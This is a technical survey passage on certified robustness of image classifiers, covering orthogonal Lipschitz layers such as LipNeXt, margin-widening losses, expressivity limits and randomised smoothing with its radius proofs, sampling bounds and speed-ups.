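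The remaining approach, manifold optimisation, changes the training algorithm itself. W starts out orthogonal, and every update moves it to another orthogonal matrix.

### The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix

One well-known parameterisation is W = exp(θ − θᵀ). The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and its exponential is the sum

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The result is always orthogonal. Transposing exp(A) gives exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), and exp(−A) × exp(A) = I, which is the definition of orthogonality.

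Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let θ have rows (5, 0.2) and (0.7, −3). Subtracting the transpose cancels the diagonal and leaves

A = [0, −0.5; 0.5, 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. For a matrix of this form, the sum works out to a rotation by 0.5 radians:

W = [cos 0.5, −sin 0.5; sin 0.5, cos 0.5] ≈ [0.878, −0.479; 0.479, 0.878].

The rotation turns (3, 4) into about (0.715, 4.949), and both vectors have length 5. Changing θ changes the angle of rotation but keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, so training can adjust θ freely. The formula never gives a reflection, such as the one that turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4).

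A program can add only finitely many terms of the sum. Stopping after A²/2 gives [0.875, −0.5; 0.5, 0.875], which stretches every vector by about 0.8%. Over 32 such layers the stretching could reach 28%, and a certificate computed with L = 1 would give radii 28% too large. The error falls rapidly as the angle gets smaller. At 0.01 radians, the same three terms stretch a vector by about one part in 800 million.

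### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take advantage of this by using manifold optimisation, so they apply the exponential only to the small change made at each training step.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and remove the part that would make W stop being orthogonal.
2. Use what remains to form a small skew-symmetric matrix A, scaled by a learning rate of around 0.001.
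3. Replace W with W × exp(A).

If W is a rotation by 0.5 radians and A represents a turn of 0.01 radians, the new W is a rotation by 0.51 radians. The program uses only three terms of the exponential series when A is small enough, more terms when A is larger, and the full exponential for the largest A.

The small errors still add up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also regularly returns to an earlier W and applies only half of the change made since then, which steadies training. Removing either step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The results below use the same radius unless another is given. Brau and colleagues caution that because LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

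Manifold optimisation works on ordinary matrices, but image networks usually rely on convolutions, which compute each output pixel as a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has found a way to apply manifold optimisation directly to a convolution's weights. LipNeXt instead moves information between pixels with shifts. Each pixel holds a list of features. The network multiplies this list by an orthogonal matrix, moves a sixteenth of the features one pixel left, another sixteenth right, another up and another down, and then reverses the multiplication. Features that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly and has no weights to constrain.

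Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem about convolutions that act on one feature at a time and wrap around the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves length only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to +1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This is true for the usual small convolutions, but not for ones as wide as the picture. For example, on a ring of four pixels, the weights (−½, ½, ½, ½) also preserve length.

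Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine information from different pixels. Shifting every feature also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every feature loses information about where things were in the picture.

### Losses that widen margins

Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-margin training, which builds the certificate into the loss. For a target radius c chosen by the user, the program adds √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong label before computing the cross-entropy. The correct label still has the highest score only if its original margin was large enough to certify the radius c.

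For the cat picture, suppose L is 1 and c is 0.5. The addition is 0.71, and the scores become (4.0, 3.21, 1.71). Cat still leads because the certified radius of 1.06 is larger than c, but the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.44. If c is 1.5 instead, the addition is 2.12 and the scores become (4.0, 4.62, 3.12). Dog now leads, so the loss treats the picture as misclassified.

| Scores and L | Cross-entropy | With c = 0.5 | With c = 1.5 |
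|---|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 2.5, 1.0), L = 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| (40, 25, 10), L = 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.0004 | 6.2 |

Scaling up the scores still lowers the loss for a picture already certified at c, but it now raises the loss for one that is not. To reduce the loss in the last column, training has to widen the margin relative to L. The program estimates L at every step and includes the estimate in the gradient, so training can also lower L directly.

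Setting c too high ruins the classifier. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that when c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, because its L is zero and the addition disappears.

The hinge loss is simpler. It equals the shortfall max(0, √2 × L × ε − m), where ε is the target radius, so it is zero once the margin m reaches √2 × L × ε. For the cat picture with ε = 1.5, the loss is 2.12 − 1.5 = 0.62. Anil and colleagues use an ℓ∞ version that sums the shortfalls over all the wrong labels. They give the margin needed for an ℓ∞ certificate as Lε/2, but it should be 2Lε.

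Offset cross-entropy subtracts a fixed amount from the correct label's score, which has the same effect as adding that amount to every other score. It then divides the scores by a temperature t before the softmax and multiplies the loss by t. With an offset of 0.71, raising cat's score by a small amount reduces the loss by 36% of that amount when t is 1, but by 4% when t is 0.25. A high temperature keeps widening margins that are already wide, which helps at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy more.

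*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* turns certification into classification by adding an extra label that means "abstain". In the version that uses a single constant, the score of this label is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε. For the cat picture, this is 3.21 when ε is 0.5, so cat has the highest score and the prediction is certified. When ε is 1.5, it is 4.62, and the classifier abstains. The network can then be trained for accuracy and certification together, using ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list of labels. A later loss, EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adapts the offsets to each picture's rival labels, so that training concentrates on the labels that are close.

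Fazlyab and colleagues train networks to enlarge the pairwise certified radius directly, using a smooth approximation that never exceeds it. The approximation lets every rival class influence training, not only the nearest one. Their loss includes this term only for correctly classified examples.

### Which examples get the margin

Losses also differ in how they distribute margin among examples. An earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, so it keeps pushing every correctly classified example further from the boundary, even if it is already far away. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small L is not flexible enough to give every example a wide margin. Their logit-annealing loss multiplies the offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the correct label's probability after the offset and β is a setting. With β = 1, an example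 with p = 0.5 keeps half of its loss, while one with p = 0.96 keeps only 4%. Training then concentrates on examples whose margins are still narrow.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with annealing. Certificate regularisation increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while annealing increased it only to 0.080.

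Annealing can improve certified accuracy at moderate radii but reduce it at large ones. On CIFAR-10, without additional training images, it raised the certified accuracy of the smaller of two networks from 68.9% to 69.7% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255. On ImageNet, annealing helped at every radius tested.

### What raises certified accuracy

Lai and colleagues added their changes one at a time to LiResNet, an earlier network with penalised layers, to separate the effects. The figures are certified accuracies on ImageNet.

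| Network | Radius 36/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| With the annealing loss | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| And a different way of reducing image size | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| And the orthogonal layers | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss contributed more to certified accuracy than the type of layer did. In another test, the researchers put seven kinds of constrained layer into the same CIFAR-10 design, and certified accuracy varied only from 76.4% to 78.3%. This comparison slightly favours the layers that need less memory, because the researchers had to use fewer layers of some of the other kinds to fit them in memory.

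Additional training images made a much larger difference. Adding four million images from a generative model raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with longer training on smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Increasing computation alone helped less, and the gains soon levelled off.

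That rate cannot continue indefinitely, and the curve flattens on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high. The four million generated pictures are 80 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or more than six doublings, yet they added only about eight points. The flattening may explain part of the shortfall, and generated pictures may also improve accuracy less than real ones.

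Prach and Lampert also tested whether constrained networks lack the capacity to do better. They trained one for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10 without augmenting the images. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. Another constrained design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss. They conclude that the difficulty on CIFAR-10 is generalising robustly from the available data.

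This weakens the limited-flexibility argument for the annealing loss, at least on CIFAR-10. ImageNet may be different. When Hu and colleagues increased the width of LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network deeper helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points.

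Prach and Lampert offer an explanation for why robust learning needs so much data. In their theoretical example, each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The sign of one additional coordinate also gives the label, but its magnitude is tiny. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly accurate using that coordinate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the arbitrary function, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

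Some of the useful signal in CIFAR-10 lies in directions in which the pictures vary little. When researchers removed the 512 directions with the most variation, leaving about 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. When they kept the 16 strongest directions along with all the weak ones, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified accuracy was 35%. A robust network cannot rely on signals that small changes can erase, even though those signals are useful on unaltered pictures.

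### What constrained networks cannot represent

Some limits come from the layers themselves. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet a plain ReLU network built from 1-Lipschitz layers cannot represent it. An unconstrained network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights that copy x into the pair (x, −x) have a spectral norm of √2, and so do the weights that add the two results. Dividing both sets of weights by √2 meets the constraint but gives |x|/2, which would halve a margin that depended on this function.

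Anil and colleagues prove that a network must be linear if its layers are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, its activation function never decreases, and its output changes at the maximum rate of 1 almost everywhere. ReLU, for example, discards any change to a negative value, and later layers cannot amplify the remaining change to compensate because they are 1-Lipschitz.

Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. MaxMin maps (x/√2, −x/√2) to (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), which the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) combine into exactly |x|. The absolute value is equally expressive under the ℓ2 constraint, and LipNeXt applies it to three quarters of its features.

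ReLU can also work with a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. For example, x + 2 × ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. The general rule for adding functions bounds its Lipschitz constant only by 1 + 2 = 3, but designs such as the convex potential layer come with a separate proof that the sum is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores.

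The limits are more severe in ℓ∞, where a weighted sum is 1-Lipschitz only if its absolute weights add up to at most 1. Suppose a classifier has d inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer "yes" if at least one of them is 1. Any two different input vectors are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a certified radius of ½ is possible. But if the classifier averages its inputs, a single 1 raises the average from 0 to only 1/d. With the threshold halfway between, the radius is 1/(2d), which for ten inputs is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

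In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues prove that more layers cannot solve this. Their result covers every non-constant task whose answer depends only on how many of its d binary inputs are 1. For each such task, there is a set of examples on which no network made of 1-Lipschitz weighted sums and activation functions can certify a radius above 1/(2d). This holds for any width or depth, and for any 1-Lipschitz activation function that acts on one value at a time, including the absolute value.

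Taking the maximum of the inputs solves the example, because a single 1 raises the maximum from 0 to 1. Neurons in an ℓ∞-distance network can compute this maximum. Each neuron finds the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding stored value, then adds a constant. For inputs (0.2, 0.9) and stored values (−1, −1), the largest difference is 1.9, and adding −1 gives the maximum, 0.9. Two layers of such neurons can represent every yes-or-no function of zeros and ones, although the construction may need a very wide layer. MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so some of these functions require depth proportional to d.

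Zhang and colleagues combine the two ideas in SortNet, whose neurons sort all their inputs and take a weighted sum. Sorting is slow, so they choose weights that shrink by a constant factor from one position to the next. The weighted sum then equals the average result of randomly dropping some inputs and taking the maximum of the rest. If each input has a 50% chance of being dropped, the inputs (3, 2, 1) give 3 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 1 an eighth of the time, so the average is 2.125. During training, they avoid sorting by randomly dropping inputs once and taking the maximum of the rest.

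### Attention

Ordinary dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine tokens, has no single Lipschitz constant L that holds for every input. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights are a softmax of that token's products with each of them. Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, a and −a, and every learned weight is 1. The first token's products are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three, which is 0. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, its output moves about (1 + 2a²)/3 times as far. That factor is 67 when a is 10 and about 6,667 when a is 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

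One replacement for standard attention compares tokens by their squared distance instead of their product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite, but the bound on it grows with the length of the text. LipsFormer compares only the directions of the tokens. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's values and can therefore magnify changes without limit as the spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows parts of the transformer's layout but uses shifts instead of attention.

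## Randomised smoothing as a margin between noisy votes

1-Lipschitz networks need specially built layers, so they still can't use ordinary attention. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it limits how fast a vote over noisy inputs can change, however fast the network's own scores change. It builds a new, smoothed classifier around an existing one, called the base model. To label an input, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the base model on them, and returns the label with the most votes.

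The standard noise is Gaussian: every input value receives an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the base model gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its label under every ℓ2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

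Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, about 90% of draws fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base model labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", 6% "dog" and 4% "rabbit". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) = −1.55, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55) ≈ 0.71. If we know only the share for "cat", we have to allow for the remaining 10% all being "dog", and the radius falls to 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, since on a picture of CIFAR-10's size its typical length is about 28, or 39 times the larger radius.

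### The worst-case half-space

When an attacker moves the photograph by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The base model stays the same, so "cat" loses votes only because the cloud now covers different points. We know only that 90% of the original cloud lay in the region that the base model labels "cat". In the proof, we find the worst case among all regions containing 90% of the original cloud, which is the one containing the smallest share of the moved cloud.

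The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, shows that this region consists of the points where the moved cloud is least dense relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's rises in the direction of δ and is constant in every perpendicular direction. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

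Measured in standard deviations, this boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) beyond the original photograph. If δ has length r, the moved photograph is r/σ closer to it. Cat therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

The worst region for dog is a half-space on the opposite side, towards which the cloud is moving, so dog's probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).

Cat stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, and solving for r gives R. In the example, a move of 0.71 would bring both labels to about 44.6% in the worst case.

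The radius is tight because no larger one follows from pA, pB and σ alone. If a base model's cat and dog regions are these two half-spaces, a move along δ slightly longer than R changes the smoothed label to dog. Such a base model exists for every direction of δ, so the changes that pA and pB prove safe form exactly an ℓ2 ball. A real network's regions have other shapes, and the smoothed classifier's true distance to a label change can be much larger than R. For a linear classifier with two labels, smoothing leaves every label unchanged and R equals the exact distance to the boundary.

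### The same radius as a margin certificate

The half-space argument also shows that the smoothed classifier has scores with a known Lipschitz constant. If each label's score is Φ⁻¹ of its vote probability, a move of length r changes the score by at most r/σ, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base model. Two other groups published a general version in 2019 that covers the noisy average of any function with values between 0 and 1.

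In the example, cat's score is 1.28 and dog's is −1.55, so the margin is 2.84. Moving the input a distance r can lower cat's score by at most r/σ and raise dog's by at most r/σ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2r/σ. Dividing 2.84 by 2/σ = 4 gives a radius of 0.71 again.

The ℓ2 certificate for Lipschitz networks divides the margin by √2 × L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. Here each score separately has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and using that as L would make the radius 41% too large. With two labels, one score gains exactly what the other loses, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). The vector therefore moves √2 times as far as either score, so L is √2/σ and √2 × L is 2/σ. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use this factor to write both kinds of radius as a margin divided by a Lipschitz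 constant.

One could also use the vote probabilities themselves as scores. They change at a rate of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ, which gives a radius of 0.53 in the example. This version can never certify a radius greater than about 1.25σ, because the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Probabilities near 0 or 1 change much more slowly than the maximum rate, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this by stretching the ends of the scale.

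### Estimating the votes

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count. The bound exceeds the true pA with a probability of at most α, usually set to 0.001.
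4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate with a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the label may have won the first batch by chance. The last step assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so it uses the simpler radius. In the example, 90,000 votes for cat give a bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius is about 0.56.

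Sampling limits the radius even when all n votes agree, because the lower bound is then α^(1/n) rather than 1. For 100,000 votes and an α of 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81.

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

This cap applies even to a base model that labels every input "cat" and so has an infinite true radius. The cap is why published curves of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at some radius.

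Certifying a picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures because the top two labels were too close to separate. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

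### Using the runner-up's own share

The simpler radius is zero whenever pA is ½ or less, but a separate bound on pB can still certify such a picture. For example, if cat has 40% of the votes, no other label has more than 10%, and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.26. The separate bound helps most when heavy noise spreads the votes across many labels. On a sample of ImageNet pictures, Delattre and colleagues found no difference between the two radii at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the radius with a separate bound was more than twice as large on average, and at σ = 0.6 the simpler radius was zero.

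The separate bound needs care because the votes also determine which label is the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to earlier work that split the allowed failure probability α into only two halves. Splitting α equally among all labels is sound, but on ImageNet it allows each label's bound a failure probability of only one in a million, which makes every bound wider.

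The remedy uses the first small batch of votes to sort the labels into groups. The leader and the runner-up each get their own group, and all other labels share one. If the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes labels out of it and treats them separately. On ImageNet this usually left three to five groups, so each received a much larger share of α. Certified accuracy was close to that of the simpler radius at small radii and to that of the equal split at large radii.

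### What the failure probability covers

The 0.1% failure probability is the maximum chance that the random noise drawn while certifying one input gives a lower bound on pA that is too high. If the bound is too high, the radius may be too large. If the bound is correct, the guarantee covers every change within the radius. In a test on 10,000 pictures, the expected number of errors is at most ten. Repeating the procedure on the same picture and keeping the largest radius would raise the chance of an error.

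The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which counts infinitely many votes. A program that predicts from a finite sample of votes can still abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make it abstain often by moving the input almost to the edge of the certified ball, where the top two labels may nearly tie.

Rounding is another source of error. The theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact addition, but a computer rounds both, and the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal its original value. A base model that reacted to those digits could change its votes far more abruptly than the half-space argument allows. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that rounding can produce false certificates and proposes a sound procedure. A partial safeguard is to calculate the radius from the vote count so that rounding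 in that step can only make the radius smaller. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) did this for one of their experiments in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* and noted that it does not validate the noise generator or the network's arithmetic.

### How much noise to add

For a given pA, doubling σ doubles the radius, but more noise hides more of the image and lowers pA. For a linear classifier with two labels, the two effects cancel exactly. An input 0.64 from the boundary has a pA of 0.90 when σ is 0.5 and 0.74 when σ is 1, and both give a radius of 0.64. For neural networks, the best σ depends on the radius being certified. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best of several σ values for each radius.

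| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radii where this σ did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a program enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction by copying pixels, every original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging a block reduces its noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large with no loss of information. The certified radius also grows fourfold, but this doesn't protect the original picture any better, because changing a whole block takes four times the ℓ2 length of changing one pixel by the same amount.

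The theorem holds for any base model, but most networks do badly on noisy pictures unless they have trained on them. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without noise on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. When the training pictures were clean, sampling could certify the correct label at some radius, however small, for only 8.4% of test pictures. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%.

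Another approach puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The pair counts as one base model, so the theorem still applies. Delattre and colleagues report results for an existing system that combines a denoising diffusion model with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 51.6%, compared with 37% in the table above. The classifier was also a newer design, so the denoiser may not account for the whole gain.

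### Margin, variance and the Lipschitz constant

Training with noise also makes the network itself smoother. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap* estimates how fast a network's outputs change near a picture by searching for the steepest change within a distance of 0.15. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 235 without training noise, 27 with a σ of 0.12 and 3.8 with a σ of 1.0. The product of the layer constants stayed between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹² throughout, so a layer-by-layer certificate would not have shown the improvement.

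A smoother base model also makes sampling more precise. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function's values under the noise by σ² × l², where l is the function's Lipschitz constant. Counting votes discards this benefit. If the base model's probability for cat varies only between 0.49 and 0.51 across noisy copies, its vote still flips like a coin toss, with the largest variance a vote can have.

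The 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues therefore averages outputs such as softmax probabilities. It uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose allowance for sampling error shrinks when the observed variance is small. With 100,000 samples and an α of 0.001, the allowance is about 0.004 for votes split 90 to 10, but 0.0005 for outputs with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging softmax outputs also narrows the margin, because softmax gives some probability to every label, whereas each vote counts for only one. Sharpening the softmax makes it more like a vote, so one can look for the setting that best balances a wide margin against a small allowance.

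Their program tries several settings on the same samples and keeps the one with the widest margin after the allowance. With the denoised base model, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 58.3% to 60.2%, and on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 from 51.6% to 53.9%. But the selection weakens the guarantee. The program computes each margin at the full failure level, although the best of several estimates is more likely to be too high than any one of them. Each setting also defines a slightly different smoothed classifier, and the certificate does not cover the case where an altered picture leads the program to choose a different setting.

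If the base model has a known Lipschitz constant, Delattre and colleagues combine it with the effect of the noise to prove a bound for the averaged outputs. This bound is up to 21% lower than the limit from either alone, which makes the radius about 26% larger. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 38.3% with the ordinary Lipschitz certificate, 38.1% with smoothing and 43.8% with both. Unlike the ordinary Lipschitz certificate, the two that use smoothing are subject to the sampling failure probability.

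*Bridging the Theoretical Gap* uses local Lipschitz constants in the same way, to explain why attacks on smoothed classifiers succeed less often than the certificates allow. The accuracy implied by its adjusted radii is closer to the accuracy measured under attack. These radii are estimates, because the search for a local Lipschitz constant can miss the steepest change. The attack was also not aimed directly at the smoothed classifier, so part of the remaining gap is uncertain.

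### The dimension barrier

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius, and converting it to ℓ∞ is costly for large inputs. Changing each of d values by ε is a change of length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only R/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. The radius of 0.71 becomes about 3.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values it becomes 0.47/255, less than half a brightness step. For any ℓp norm with p above 2, the certified radius is

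R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other noise distributions hardly help. Their theorem covers noise that is independent for each input value, symmetric around zero, continuous, and of standard deviation σ. If pA is at least ½ and pA + pB is at most 1, the largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify from the two probabilities is at most

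σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

With σ = 0.5 and the cat and dog shares of 0.90 and 0.06, this is about 5.9/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10. So no noise of this kind can double the Gaussian radius at the same σ and vote shares.

The proof considers a base model whose output depends only on the sum of the input values. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d values gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d, while adding ε to each value moves the sum by εd. Shifting each value by an amount on the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote. Some distributions give a much smaller radius than Gaussian noise. For noise spread uniformly between −b and b, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, which is about 0.14/255 for σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that the shape of the distribution had almost no effect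 on pA at a fixed σ, which suggests that a better-shaped distribution would not make up for a smaller radius by letting the base model keep more of its votes.

The theorem allows σ to grow with the input size. Copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block multiplies both √d and the tolerable σ by four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Kumar and colleagues object that pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the noise cannot keep growing without damaging accuracy. Extra pixels that carry new detail also do not average out the noise the way copied pixels do.

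Another way around the barrier is to use more information than pA, pB and σ, because the theorem has to hold for every base model that fits those numbers. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also collects votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base models. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the input onto a lower-dimensional space, so changes outside that space don't affect the label. Both methods are consistent with the theorem, because each adds an assumption or a measurement that the theorem leaves out.

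### Votes after filtering

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base model's confidence is low and count votes only from the rest. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the remaining votes are for "cat". A random copy then has only a 9% chance of passing the filter and being labelled "cat". The half-space argument applies to the 9%, because that is the probability of landing in a fixed region, but not to the 90%, which is a ratio whose denominator changes as the input moves.

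Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the base model labels "cat", and above 1, which it labels "dog". At the input −0.1, cat gets 57.6% of the votes from the copies the filter keeps, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. If the total includes the discarded copies, cat gets 18.4% and dog 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1.

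This correction is sound for every fixed filter and requires no extra runs of the base model, but it can greatly reduce certified accuracy. Khilji and colleagues tested the published code and CIFAR-10 network of AuditVotes, a system that keeps only copies with a top softmax probability above 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the original calculation counted 60.1% of test pictures as correct and certified. The corrected figure was 32.0%, lower than the 39.2% achieved without the filter. In a separate search over 128 pictures, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the radii that the original calculation gave.

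A filter needs no correction if the inputs it keeps form a convex set, because the shares among surviving votes are then safe to use. For some other filters, a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread gives a larger radius than the correction does. This method, tested with one such filter on 2,000 pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, certified 892 correct labels at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 for the correction. Smoothing without a filter certified 948.

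### Faster certificates

Brau and colleagues name heavy computation and a probabilistic guarantee as the two drawbacks of smoothing. Some of this computation can be avoided without weakening the guarantee. Programs can stop sampling early on easy pictures by using confidence bounds that remain valid whenever they stop. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, one such method took 1.2 seconds per picture instead of 9.8 and certified about as many.

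In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace sampling at the time of use with a second network. They first run the usual sampling on the training pictures, then train the second network to predict the vote shares from a clean picture. On separate calibration pictures, they measure how far its predictions exceed the sampled lower bounds, and subtract a fixed allowance from every later prediction. A new picture then needs one run of the network instead of 10,000 runs of the base model. The share of test pictures with a correct label and a positive radius was 70.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.9% for sampling, and the gap was at most 0.84 percentage points on all four datasets. The computation saved exceeds that used in preparation after about 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, or roughly 200,000 when compared with sampling that stops early.

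The guarantee is weaker in several ways. The main results allow a failure probability of 25% for both methods, against the usual 0.1%. For the second network, this probability is only an average over pictures like those in the calibration set. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label is constant around the picture, but users receive the second network's label. An attacker who alters the picture may fool that network even where the smoothed classifier would have kept the same label.

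Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, approximately calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. It treats the network's features as a linear function of the input near the picture, which makes the logits approximately Gaussian. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it took 10.8 seconds, compared with 123.5 for ordinary sampling. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

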